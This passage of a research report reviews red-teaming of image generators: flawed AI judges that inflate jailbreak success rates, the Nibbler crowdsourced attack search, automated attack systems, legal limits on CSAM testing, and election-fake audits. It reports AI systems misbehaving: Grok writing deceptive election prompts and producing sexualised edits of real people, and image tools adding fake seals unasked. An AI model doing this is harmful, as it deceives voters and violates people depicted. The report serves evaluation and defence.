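The 0.3% in the last row exaggerates the fall because it is a share of images rather than requests. The three images came from at most three of the 33 requests, so the share of requests fell from 52% to 9% or less, which is still a large drop.

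Bad judging does so much damage here because these methods learn from the judge's scores. Each round of training favours requests that the judge counts as successes, including those that produce harmless images it misclassifies. After enough rounds, the method may be very good at producing such images and no better at getting past the service's safeguards. The old judges overstated how well the attacks worked and also kept them from improving. When Kharlapenko and colleagues trained the same methods with Gemini's scores instead, the share of violating images rose from 0% to 13.0% for Hong and colleagues' method, from 2.9% to 8.3% for Xu and colleagues', and from 0.3% to 1.7% for Cao and colleagues'.

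The comparison is not perfectly fair to the earlier papers. Xu and colleagues released no usable code, so Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt their method from the published description. Cao and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with ten requests that they did not publish, so the rerun used 33 others. Kharlapenko and colleagues were also presenting a rival method and stood to gain from low scores for the others. These limitations don't explain how one judge could report 100% for a set of images in which a better judge found no violations.

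### What a stronger method found

Their own method spent 2,500 images per service looking for approaches that worked, and then up to 1,500 more using the best five. Each request got three tries, and a request counted as a success if any of its three images was a violation. For nudity, the second stage gave these results:

| Service | Requests flagged by Gemini | Requests confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
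| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 13%" therefore comes from DALL·E 3, a 2023 model. Each request was tried three times, so the figure corresponds to between 4.4% and 13.3% of images, depending on whether the successful requests worked once or every time. The figure also reflects an attacker who has already practised on the service thousands of times. In the search stage, the success rate on DALL·E 3 was 5.2%.

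The differences between services are more useful than the headline figure. In the search stage, people confirmed violations for 40.1% of requests to Leonardo.ai and 1.5% of requests to GPT Image 2. A method whose results vary this much between services can distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, as Kaur asks. Its low score on GPT Image 2 is therefore evidence of better protection against this kind of attack, whereas the zeros from the older methods were not.

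No one outside the team has confirmed these labels. The annotators all belonged to the author team and worked with minimal guidance and no examples. The same team wrote Gemini's criteria, which gave Gemini an advantage over judges whose makers had defined nudity differently. The team also chose many of the images by their Gemini score and included more of the high-scoring ones. Violations that Gemini missed would mostly be among the low-scoring images, so its true recall may be lower than the table suggests.

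The main comparison covers only female nudity, the harm on which annotators agreed most, though their agreement was still only moderate. For most of the other harms, the team did not check every flagged image but multiplied the flagged rate by the judge's precision on a labelled sample. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, one person labelled only 60 images per run. The resulting estimates are often higher than those for nudity. They range from 21% to 33% of requests for hateful images across the three services, and for self-injury they are 47% on Nano Banana 2 and 0.9% on DALL·E 3. A gap as large as the one for self-injury is probably real, but smaller gaps could easily reflect disagreement about which images count as harmful.

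### Correcting a flagged rate

When the judge's errors are known, a tester can try to correct for them:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds back the violations it missed. InternVL2 had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.79 on DALL·E 3 images. If it flags 10% of the images in a new test, the corrected rate is 10% × 0.35 ÷ 0.79, or about 4.4%.

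This holds only if violations are about as common in the new test as they were in the images used to calibrate the judge, because precision changes with the violation rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues calibrated InternVL2 on 189 images, of which 53 (28%) were violations. Its scores imply that it flagged about 120 of them, including 78 of the 136 that were not explicit violations. That is a false positive rate of 57%. Here is what the formula would give if the judge kept this false positive rate and its recall on sets with fewer violations:

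| True violation rate | Images flagged | Precision | Rate according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 63% | 35% | 28% |
| 10% | 60% | 13% | 26% |
| 2% | 58% | 3% | 26% |

The formula gives the correct rate in the first row but overstates it thirteenfold in the last. The 4.4% has a problem too, because InternVL2, with a false positive rate of 57%, could never flag as few as 10% of images. If it flagged that few in a real test, the new images would have to be very different from the calibration set, and the tester would have no good reason to trust the precision measured on that set.

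A safer correction uses the false positive rate in place of precision:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978, because it still works when the new test has a different share of violations. Gemini's scores on the DALL·E 3 images imply a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 13%. If Gemini flagged 20% of a new set, this formula would estimate the true violation rate at 12%, and the one based on precision would put it at 19%.

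The better formula cannot make up for an inaccurate judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall and the false positive rate are close together. For InternVL2 they are only 22 points apart, so an error of one point in the flagged rate shifts the estimated violation rate by almost five points. A flagged rate of 10% would give a negative estimate. Even a decent judge requires a lot of human labelling. In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human-labelled cases to get an uncertainty interval less than ten percentage points wide, which is still far too wide for a service with a true violation rate of 3%.

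Both formulas also assume that the judge has the same error rates on every system, which may not be true. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true violation rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's results put the violation rate at 46% for one system, where it misses more violations, and 60% for the other, where it raises more false alarms. Gemini's recall, for example, is 70% on DALL·E 3 and 91% on Nano Banana 2. Testers therefore need separate error rates for each service and, ideally, for each attack method.

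When violations are rare, the simplest solution is for people to check every flagged image, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for their main nudity results. This removes false alarms but doesn't find violations that were never flagged, so their 13.3% figure is best read as a minimum for those requests.

### Why benchmark papers report good judges

Benchmark papers report much better results for AI judges than the audit does. UniSAFE reports a correlation of 0.962 with human ratings, and FVH-Bench reports 0.89 to 0.94. Peng and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 94.4% of verdicts when it had information about what the user wanted. These findings are compatible with the audit because they come from different measurements made under easier conditions.

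For the UniSAFE figure, Lee and colleagues calculated a mean severity score for each of 20 combinations of model and task, and correlated the judges' means with the human ones. Averaging partly cancels out mistakes on single images. The correlation can also be high when a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, as long as it puts the combinations in roughly the right order. So the figure supports UniSAFE's rankings of models, but it can't show that a judge gets individual images right or that its violation rate is accurate.

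FVH-Bench does compare scores for individual images, but refusals are rare and most of its images are harmful. Zhu and colleagues also gave their judges the original request and told them which type of harm to look for. The judges had to decide how fully an image fulfilled a known request, which is easier than finding a few violations among hundreds of near misses.

Adversarial testing produces many near misses, because methods that learn from a judge drift towards whatever that judge gets wrong. People also find these images harder to judge. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports an agreement score of 0.786 between two annotators who sorted 400 generated images into safe and unsafe, well above the 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity in Kharlapenko and colleagues' audit. The two studies used different scales, so their scores are only roughly comparable. A judge that works well on a benchmark still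 needs a new check before anyone uses it to score an attack.

### Text models had the problem first

Researchers on text models found inflated success rates earlier. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) noted that many papers claimed success rates near 100%. When they tried to reproduce a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4, the model didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and gave a criminal nothing useful.

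One study of attacks on text models had five people rate 1,361 answers from 1 to 5, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and compared them with the scores of automatic judges. The crudest judge, which only looked for refusal phrases, scored answers 0.48 too high on average. Its ranking of the 17 attack methods was partly the reverse of the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.39. One reason is that methods that get past safety training often make the model less capable, so the answers that look most like successes can be the least useful. Similarly, rewriting an image request to avoid the filters can also remove the harmful content.

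Souly and colleagues' own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal or an answer with no useful content scores 0. On average, this judge's scores were only 0.01 higher than the human ratings.

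*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) still uses StrongREJECT as a second opinion and counts any score above zero as a failure, with 0.5 as a stricter cutoff. Other studies use 0.5 as the main cutoff, so two papers with the same well-tested judge can report rates that aren't comparable.

The most recent evidence on text judges is mixed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, a judge that breaks a request into smaller questions and scores each one, was the most accurate, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT was second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES's developers had built one of the two sets, but JADES also scored highest on the other, which came from the makers of a competing judge.

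Here too, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. In the second set, 73 of 330 answers were real successes, so a judge that labeled every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, reached 85.5%, but only about 55 of the roughly 85 answers it flagged as successes (64.7%) were real ones. Its estimate of the overall success rate would be 26%, fairly close to the true 22% despite many wrong verdicts.

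*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is far more pessimistic. It compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels for answers from four open text models and found that the judges did little better than chance. Averaging the judges didn't help, and on some types of request nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. On one model, the attack method that relied most on repeated tries had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

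The two studies share one judge, a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench. It was right on 88.3% of the answers in Mu's first set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, on answers to requests that no attack method had altered, it was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Its accuracy was probably lower mainly because the second study, to save money, had people label only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged. That removed nearly all the obvious refusals, and the harmless answers that remained had already fooled one judge. "Coin flip" is therefore a fair description of judges on the hardest cases, but too harsh for a whole test, which is mostly plain refusals.

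So text research has not solved the problem, but it is ahead in two ways. StrongREJECT appeared in February 2024, two and a half years before Kharlapenko and colleagues audited image judges and found much the same faults. Text researchers also share their labelled answers, so Mu could test six judges on other teams' data. Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to publish their code and their criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, but they are withholding the unsafe images. This is responsible, since the images are themselves harmful, but another team can't rescore them with a different judge and would have to produce and label a new set.

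## Human red teaming and its legal limits

The attack methods in the last section start with a known target, such as a nude picture, and search for a prompt that produces it. Human testers can also notice harms that nobody listed in advance. But their work is slow and unpleasant, and in many countries it is a crime to generate child sexual abuse images, even to test whether a model can produce them.

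### An open search for harmless-looking requests

In 2023, researchers from Google, Harvard and other institutions invited the public to find requests that look harmless but produce harmful images, and *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round. Such requests are a problem because they contain little for a prompt filter to detect and because ordinary users can send them by accident. OpenAI had acknowledged in its early testing of DALL·E 2 that it had not examined such failures enough.

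Participants typed a request on a website and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. When they found a harmful image, they submitted it with notes on how the request had worked, what the harm was and which group it affected. Five professional raters then judged each submission. Participants earned points for each rater who considered the request safe and the image unsafe. The organisers multiplied the total by a creativity score, so participants who repeated one trick scored poorly.

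Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried at least one request and 88 submitted results, totaling 1,518 request-image pairs. One enthusiast tried about 7,000 requests and supplied over a third of the submissions. Website statistics suggest that more than half the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

Quaye and colleagues also ran proprietary safety classifiers on the submissions. They counted an item as unsafe unless at least three of the five raters called it safe. The text classifiers missed 69% of the unsafe requests, and the image classifiers missed 14% of the unsafe images.

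In about 470 submissions (31%), most raters considered the request safe but the image was unsafe, which was the combination the organisers had asked for. Another 504 requests passed the text classifiers but not the raters, and 87% of them led to unsafe images. A prompt filter that understood context as well as a person does could stop those 504. A human moderator would probably have approved the 470, so a service would have to catch the finished image or prevent the model from generating it.

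For more than half the submissions, participants said they had used no particular tactic, or one not on the organisers' list. Their notes revealed two groups of failures that the organisers had not anticipated. One came from wordplay and the models' poor grasp of language. The models tended to ignore words such as "not", so a user who asks for a picture without blood may get blood. The other came from gaps in the models' knowledge of religion, culture and history. Some of these images broke a religion's rules on food or drink, and others came from phrases that sound innocent unless the reader knows their meaning in a particular culture. A benchmark built from a list of forbidden things would probably miss most of these failures.

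Recognising such failures depends on who is looking. Participants marked 821 submissions as sexually explicit, and at least three of the 14 raters did the same for 769. Participants marked 407 submissions as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters did so for only three submissions. The organisers suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they see as a stereotype, and they think the raters were a much less varied group than the participants. If they are right, a company that sends every report to one moderation team will miss some of the problems its outside testers find.

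### Automated successors

*ART* (2024) automates the search with two AI models that take turns. One writes a request, and the other looks at the resulting image and suggests a change. Separate detectors check that the request looks safe and the image looks unsafe. The method succeeded 56% to 63% of the time on three open models. *ART* argues that crowdsourcing is expensive, that volunteers in an open challenge are hard to protect, and that cultural differences among raters introduce errors.

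Those same differences may have helped Nibbler's participants find failures that the organisers had missed. Replacing raters with detectors also introduces the detectors' errors. To train ART, its developers collected safe-looking requests from a public gallery and kept those whose images had set off at least one of three detectors. One of these, Q16, raised many false alarms on DALL·E 3 images in Kharlapenko and colleagues' audit. A system trained on such examples may partly learn to produce false alarms.

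Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, had people check some of the results. Their system starts from 330 harmless requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of harm. It rewrites each one over 20 rounds and makes three images per round. An attempt succeeds if the request passes OpenAI's moderation filter and the judge flags at least one of the three images. These are the success rates on two open models, with the human verdicts in the last three rows:

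| Who judged | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA Guard | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| Google SafeSearch | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| At least one of three people | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| At least two of three people | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| All three people | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The Gemma figures are the least trustworthy, because Gemma also guided the search towards whatever it flags. SafeSearch checks mainly for sexual and violent content, so it misses many of the 11 kinds of harm.

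The human judges applied a stricter test, because they assessed single images instead of sets of three and also had to decide whether the request looked harmless. If each image had an independent 11% chance of success, a set of three would succeed 30% of the time, so judging images singly explains only part of the gap. The human verdicts support the claim that the new system is better than ART, since at least two people confirmed 5.5% of ART's results on FLUX.

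People probably succeed no more often per request than these systems do. In Nibbler, 470 of about 12,000 requests (4%) clearly succeeded, although the generators were older and the raters different. But the automated systems work from fixed lists of harms, with seven kinds in ART and 11 in Ma and colleagues' system, so neither is designed to report a harm that its developers didn't think of.

### Specialists, and what the work does to testers

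None of the company release documents discussed earlier describes its human testers as fully as Quaye and colleagues do, although OpenAI's March 2025 addendum does say where its outside red teamers came from. In the clearest example of a specialist affecting a release, a bioweapons expert's review led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards in April 2026.

In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) found that few companies publicly discuss red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, possibly because they fear legal consequences. In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and several others adopted a set of principles from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. The principles include such testing. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for such material, but its published account did not explain how.

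Moderators, police officers and data labelers who see abuse material often suffer psychologically, and red teamers see similar pictures. Some xAI workers said they had come across AI-generated CSAM, according to Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*.

Testing images is probably harder on people than testing text. Rauh and colleagues point out that people remember images better than text, which applies to testers as much as to users. Testers also take in a picture at once, whereas they can stop reading a vile story after the first line. They can see a lot of images, too. At 12 per request, Nibbler's busiest participant could have seen up to 86,000 in a few months.

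Nibbler's organisers encouraged participants to set their own limits on the kinds of harm they would look at, and gave them support material and a contact address. They thought it unethical to make participants judge other people's submissions, so they paid professionals who had support tailored to the work to do it instead. Quaye and colleagues did not set out to test whether these sensible precautions prevent distress.

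Automation protects people more directly, because nobody has to look at most of the images. Ma and colleagues' system makes almost 20,000 images in a standard run on one generator, while their annotators checked 3,520 images across four methods and four generators. Those checks showed how much the automatic judges had overstated success, so some human viewing is hard to avoid. Human viewing is also slow. Nibbler's raters spent about five minutes on each submission, or more than 630 hours in total.

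### When a successful test is a crime

All these methods depend on testers being allowed to make a harmful image, keep it and show it to other people, but the law generally prohibits this for CSAM.

The direct way to test whether an image generator can produce CSAM is to send it hostile requests and look at the results. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image, and deleting it does not undo the offence. Keeping the image as evidence is possession, and sending it to colleagues for a second opinion may be distribution. The company therefore risks prosecution exactly when a test finds a fault. It also can't use the practices that make other tests reliable, such as having several raters judge each image or sharing a labelled set with other researchers.

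*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the industry group Tech Coalition, advises testers to imitate the behavior of real offenders while staying within the law. Testers of image generators often cannot do both.

US law is less clear-cut, but that does little to help testers. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Stanford technology policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn (2024) concludes that the constitutional right to free speech protects some AI-generated CSAM but not other kinds, such as fake pornographic images of real teenage girls. Whether an image is protected depends largely on what it shows, which a tester learns only after the model has made it.

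When Mithani wrote in September 2025, federal law had no exemption for people who test models for CSAM. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own law, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky.

Pfefferkorn proposes a safe harbour, a narrow law under which companies could test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Other options would be quicker but weaker. The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did in 2022 for good-faith research into computer security, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for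 a whole industry.

The main worry about a safe harbour is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would make abuse harder, but it would also exclude independent academics and volunteers, so nobody could run a public challenge like Nibbler under it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection either. Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who see the proposal as a favour to large technology companies.

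The proposal got more attention after xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok in December 2025, and users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less. Pfefferkorn (2026) responded in The New York Times with *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, which argues, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that the law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers and that this frightens companies away from testing.

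That argument is convincing for images of children but much less so for images of adults. A company can ask adult employees for permission to test whether its product will undress them in their photographs. The resulting images would be unpleasant to handle, but they would be consensual.

### The UK's authorised testers

The UK has gone further than the US by creating a legal route for such tests, which the government announced on 12 November 2025 in amendments to a crime bill. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explains that the government acted because companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or nonconsensual intimate images, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. The bill already let ministers authorise tests for CSAM. The amendments extended that power to the other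 two kinds of image and to other forms of child abuse material, such as advice on grooming.

The bill is now law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the testing power, in section 111, took effect on 29 June 2026. The section allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. Testers do not have this defence until a minister has made the regulations and the testers have been authorised.

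The Act does not list who may test. The UK government's press release announcing the scheme, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used to do so.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation and can suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can also allow the government to charge fees to recover its costs, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson promised that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and that testers would work under strict safeguards. The Act does not specify those safeguards, including who may see an illegal image or how soon the tester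 must destroy it.

The defence can also cover people who need to examine a model that an offender has adapted to make CSAM. Possessing such a model is an offence under the Act, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and does not criminalise ordinary AI developers. But without the defence, a researcher who obtained such a model to study it could face prosecution.

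Section 111 allows tests but doesn't require anyone to run them or publish the results. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Another part of the Act gives some developers a reason to test. It criminalises making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the subject's consent. Test records would be useful evidence of those steps.

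The scheme is also weak because it provides a defence only to offences under UK law. A company that tests a model in London and stores the results on a server in California could still face prosecution in the US. Most of the large developers discussed here are American, so the UK scheme alone can't remove their legal risk. The IWF has urged the European Union to act on AI-generated abuse images too, after finding more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

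### Checks that avoid making the image

Companies that cannot run the direct test can look for indirect evidence. Thorn suggests judging a model by its lawful abilities, because one that can depict both children and nude adults can probably combine the two. But most general-purpose generators can draw children, so the check mainly shows whether a model can draw nudity. It does not measure how often a service's filters would stop the combination.

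Removing one of the two abilities may not be enough either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about early results from a model whose developers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still use the concept in a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses.

A company can also audit its training data by comparing the images with databases of known abuse material, but this finds only material that someone has already identified. Many companies do not screen their training data for harmful material, according to Senator Cornyn, a sponsor of a US bill on the subject. Even a model trained on data with no unsafe images can produce them, as the models in *No Safe Dose* did.

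Output classifiers need testing on real abuse material, which a developer usually cannot hold. An authorised organisation can run the classifier on its own collection and report the results. According to Mithani, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group in the US with federal authorisation to handle CSAM. Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from such partners before they can fix a fault. The results may also overstate how well a classifier works on AI-generated images. A partner's collection may contain few images from the newest generators, and Qu and colleagues found that several older classifiers did worse on generated images than on images from the web.

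Finally, a developer can disconnect the generator and test the prompt filter alone. This produces no image, but it leaves out requests that look harmless, the kind Nibbler's participants were looking for. Even with good results on all four checks, a company would not know what share of hostile requests produce an illegal image.

### Why text testers have more freedom

The law seldom stops testers of text models from keeping and sharing harmful outputs. If a chatbot explains how to break into a computer network, the tester can usually keep the answer, show it to several raters and share it with other researchers. Testers of image generators have similar freedom with most harms. They may usually make and keep violent pictures or false election photographs, so the law does not explain why companies publish so little about those harms.

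Some offences on the UK's list can involve text alone. One is possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children. A tester who asks a chatbot for such advice and saves the answer could therefore commit an offence. The list also covers obscene publications and indecent messages, both of which can be purely text.

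## Outside audits of image services in public use

Campaign groups, policy institutes and newsrooms run most outside tests of commercial image services. They open ordinary customer accounts, ask for pictures that the service should refuse, and publish the results. Many of these tests are about elections, partly because testers can usually make fake election photographs without breaking the law.

### The Brennan Center's study of election fakes

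The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, ran its tests between February and August 2026 and published them in August as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* The text half of the tests used false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens, which the team took from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that all six chatbots declined to endorse the claims, even when the testers pressed them.

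Lawrence Norden, another of the seven authors, had feared worse results, because chatbots tend to agree with users and the testers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories. In an interview in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), he described replies that praised the user's patriotism and then gave the evidence against the claim. The details were much less reliable, and half of the answers contained a factual error or a bad citation.

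*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, supports the main finding. No model in the study affirmed false claims more than 4% of the time.

The Brennan Center team then asked for fake images, video and audio, and every tool they tried produced convincing ones. The fakes included a raid on a voter registration drive, someone stuffing a drop box with mail ballots, and a federal memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions. Some tools added government seals or real officials that the team had not asked for.

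The two halves tested different things, which weakens the apparent finding that text is safe and images are not. A chatbot passed if it disagreed with a false claim, while an image tool failed if it made a fake on request. A chatbot can reject a conspiracy theory and still write a false article for someone who asks for one. In October 2026, as Ahmed notes, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write copy for a campaign that tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories.

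The team's preparation for the image tests allows a fairer comparison between chatbots and image tools. They first asked the chatbots how to make election fakes convincing, and all of them helped. They then asked for a hundred prompts that would work in any image tool. Most of the chatbots refused, saying this would spread disinformation, but Grok wrote all hundred. Every image tool then produced what Norden calls "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. Most of the chatbots therefore refused to write prompts that every image tool carried out at least some of the time, which is evidence of a gap. However, "a decent number" is not a rate, and UniSAFE's comparison of text and image output is better controlled.

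In the last part of the study, the team showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether the images were real. Most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves, and some credited the pictures to photographers or tied them to real events. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to put a digital label in the images their tools generate. But one company's label need not be readable by another's tool, and *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found in October that most chatbots were not checking for labels. Gemini was the exception in the tests Norden described in August. It read the label, got better at recognising fakes, and told users that the label was only one piece of evidence.

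### The October rerun

The team repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, and Ahmed and Doyle reported that only OpenAI had made real improvements. In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes. Its thinking version would make the federal memo only with a label saying it was fictional, and refused to remove the label, but the instant version removed it. By October, ChatGPT was answering requests about election fraud with cartoons. The instant version drew the memo as a cartoon, and the thinking version refused to make it.

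Two services got worse, and the other services changed little. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that Gemini's fakes looked more realistic than before and still carried an invisible watermark. An invisible watermark does little for a voter who sees the picture and asks a chatbot whether it is real, if the chatbot doesn't check for the watermark.

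Within a week of Ahmed and Doyle's article, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a result much less favorable to OpenAI. According to its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

Both findings can be correct. The Brennan Center's requests were about the voting process, such as ballots, machines and official memos, while NewsGuard's were about candidates. OpenAI may have tightened its rules only for the first subject. It could also have learned from the Brennan Center's examples, since the Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published them. Rerunning the same requests can't show whether the company fixed anything else. The October results therefore support the claim that ChatGPT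 became safer on requests for fake images about election fraud, but not the broader claim that it became safer for election pictures in general.

### Where companies draw the line

*Fake Image Factories*, published two years earlier, in March 2024, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested 40 requests on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, and Midjourney was the worst, failing in 65% of its runs. All the tools were particularly weak on false pictures about voting, but only some failed on candidates (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024). One likely reason is that a service can block a list of politicians' names, but a request for a picture of ballots in a bin needn't include a name.

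In January 2024, OpenAI announced that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Before that year's European elections, Kayser-Bril investigated image generators for the research group AlgorithmWatch and found, in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, that two of the largest providers were not following measures they had announced. But DALL·E did fairly well in an earlier test by NewsGuard, making pictures for 2 of 20 false news stories, while Midjourney made them for 9 and Grok for 16.

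OpenAI relaxed its rules in 2025. Later that year, the Tow Center at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok was among the most permissive and OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restricted. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the fifteen, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.

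OpenAI's results in these tests went from 10% to about half to 80%. They came from different requests, and a picture of a politician at a protest may be harmless, so the figures don't measure a trend, but they fit the change in policy. The tests also show that two different faults can produce the same failure. In 2024, Midjourney, Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus all had specific rules against election disinformation but didn't enforce them well enough. In 2026, Grok told the Brennan Center team that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. Norden suspects that this reply came from the instructions xAI publishes for Grok, which list child pornography and help with nuclear weapons as disallowed, but not election disinformation. Better filters would help in the first case, but in the second a filter could work perfectly and still let the picture through, because the company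 had not set it to block election disinformation. In a later run Grok no longer gave this explanation, but it still wrote the requests.

Auditors also have to decide how to score images that only partly fulfil a harmful request. When the Brennan Center asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway, best known for its video tools, drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. Someone scoring that picture alone might reasonably call it safe, but the team then used another company's service to replace the letters with ballots. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better, which is persuasive for a forged memo or a ballot-stuffing scene, where the nearly finished picture leaves little to edit.

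### Grok on X

In the tests so far, the auditors chose the requests. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X, so researchers could instead count the pictures real users were making.

xAI had given Grok a "spicy mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. The photo-editing feature reached X on 29 December 2025, as Newswav recounts in a repost of a story from The Independent, and users were soon undressing real people with it. Within days, several people were counting the results:

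- Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, collected about 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 posts that mentioned it.
- Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, followed Grok's account for 24 hours and gave the results to the press, including for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).
- The New York Times (2026) ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to decide whether the image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand.
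- The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images and used an AI-assisted method to classify them.

| Count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | One day in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
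| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% of images sexualised, or about 3 million |

The three million is an extrapolation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures behind it. The Center classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised and applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made in the period:

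$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

If the sample was truly random, the error from chance is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images. Scaling up from those gives about 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone.

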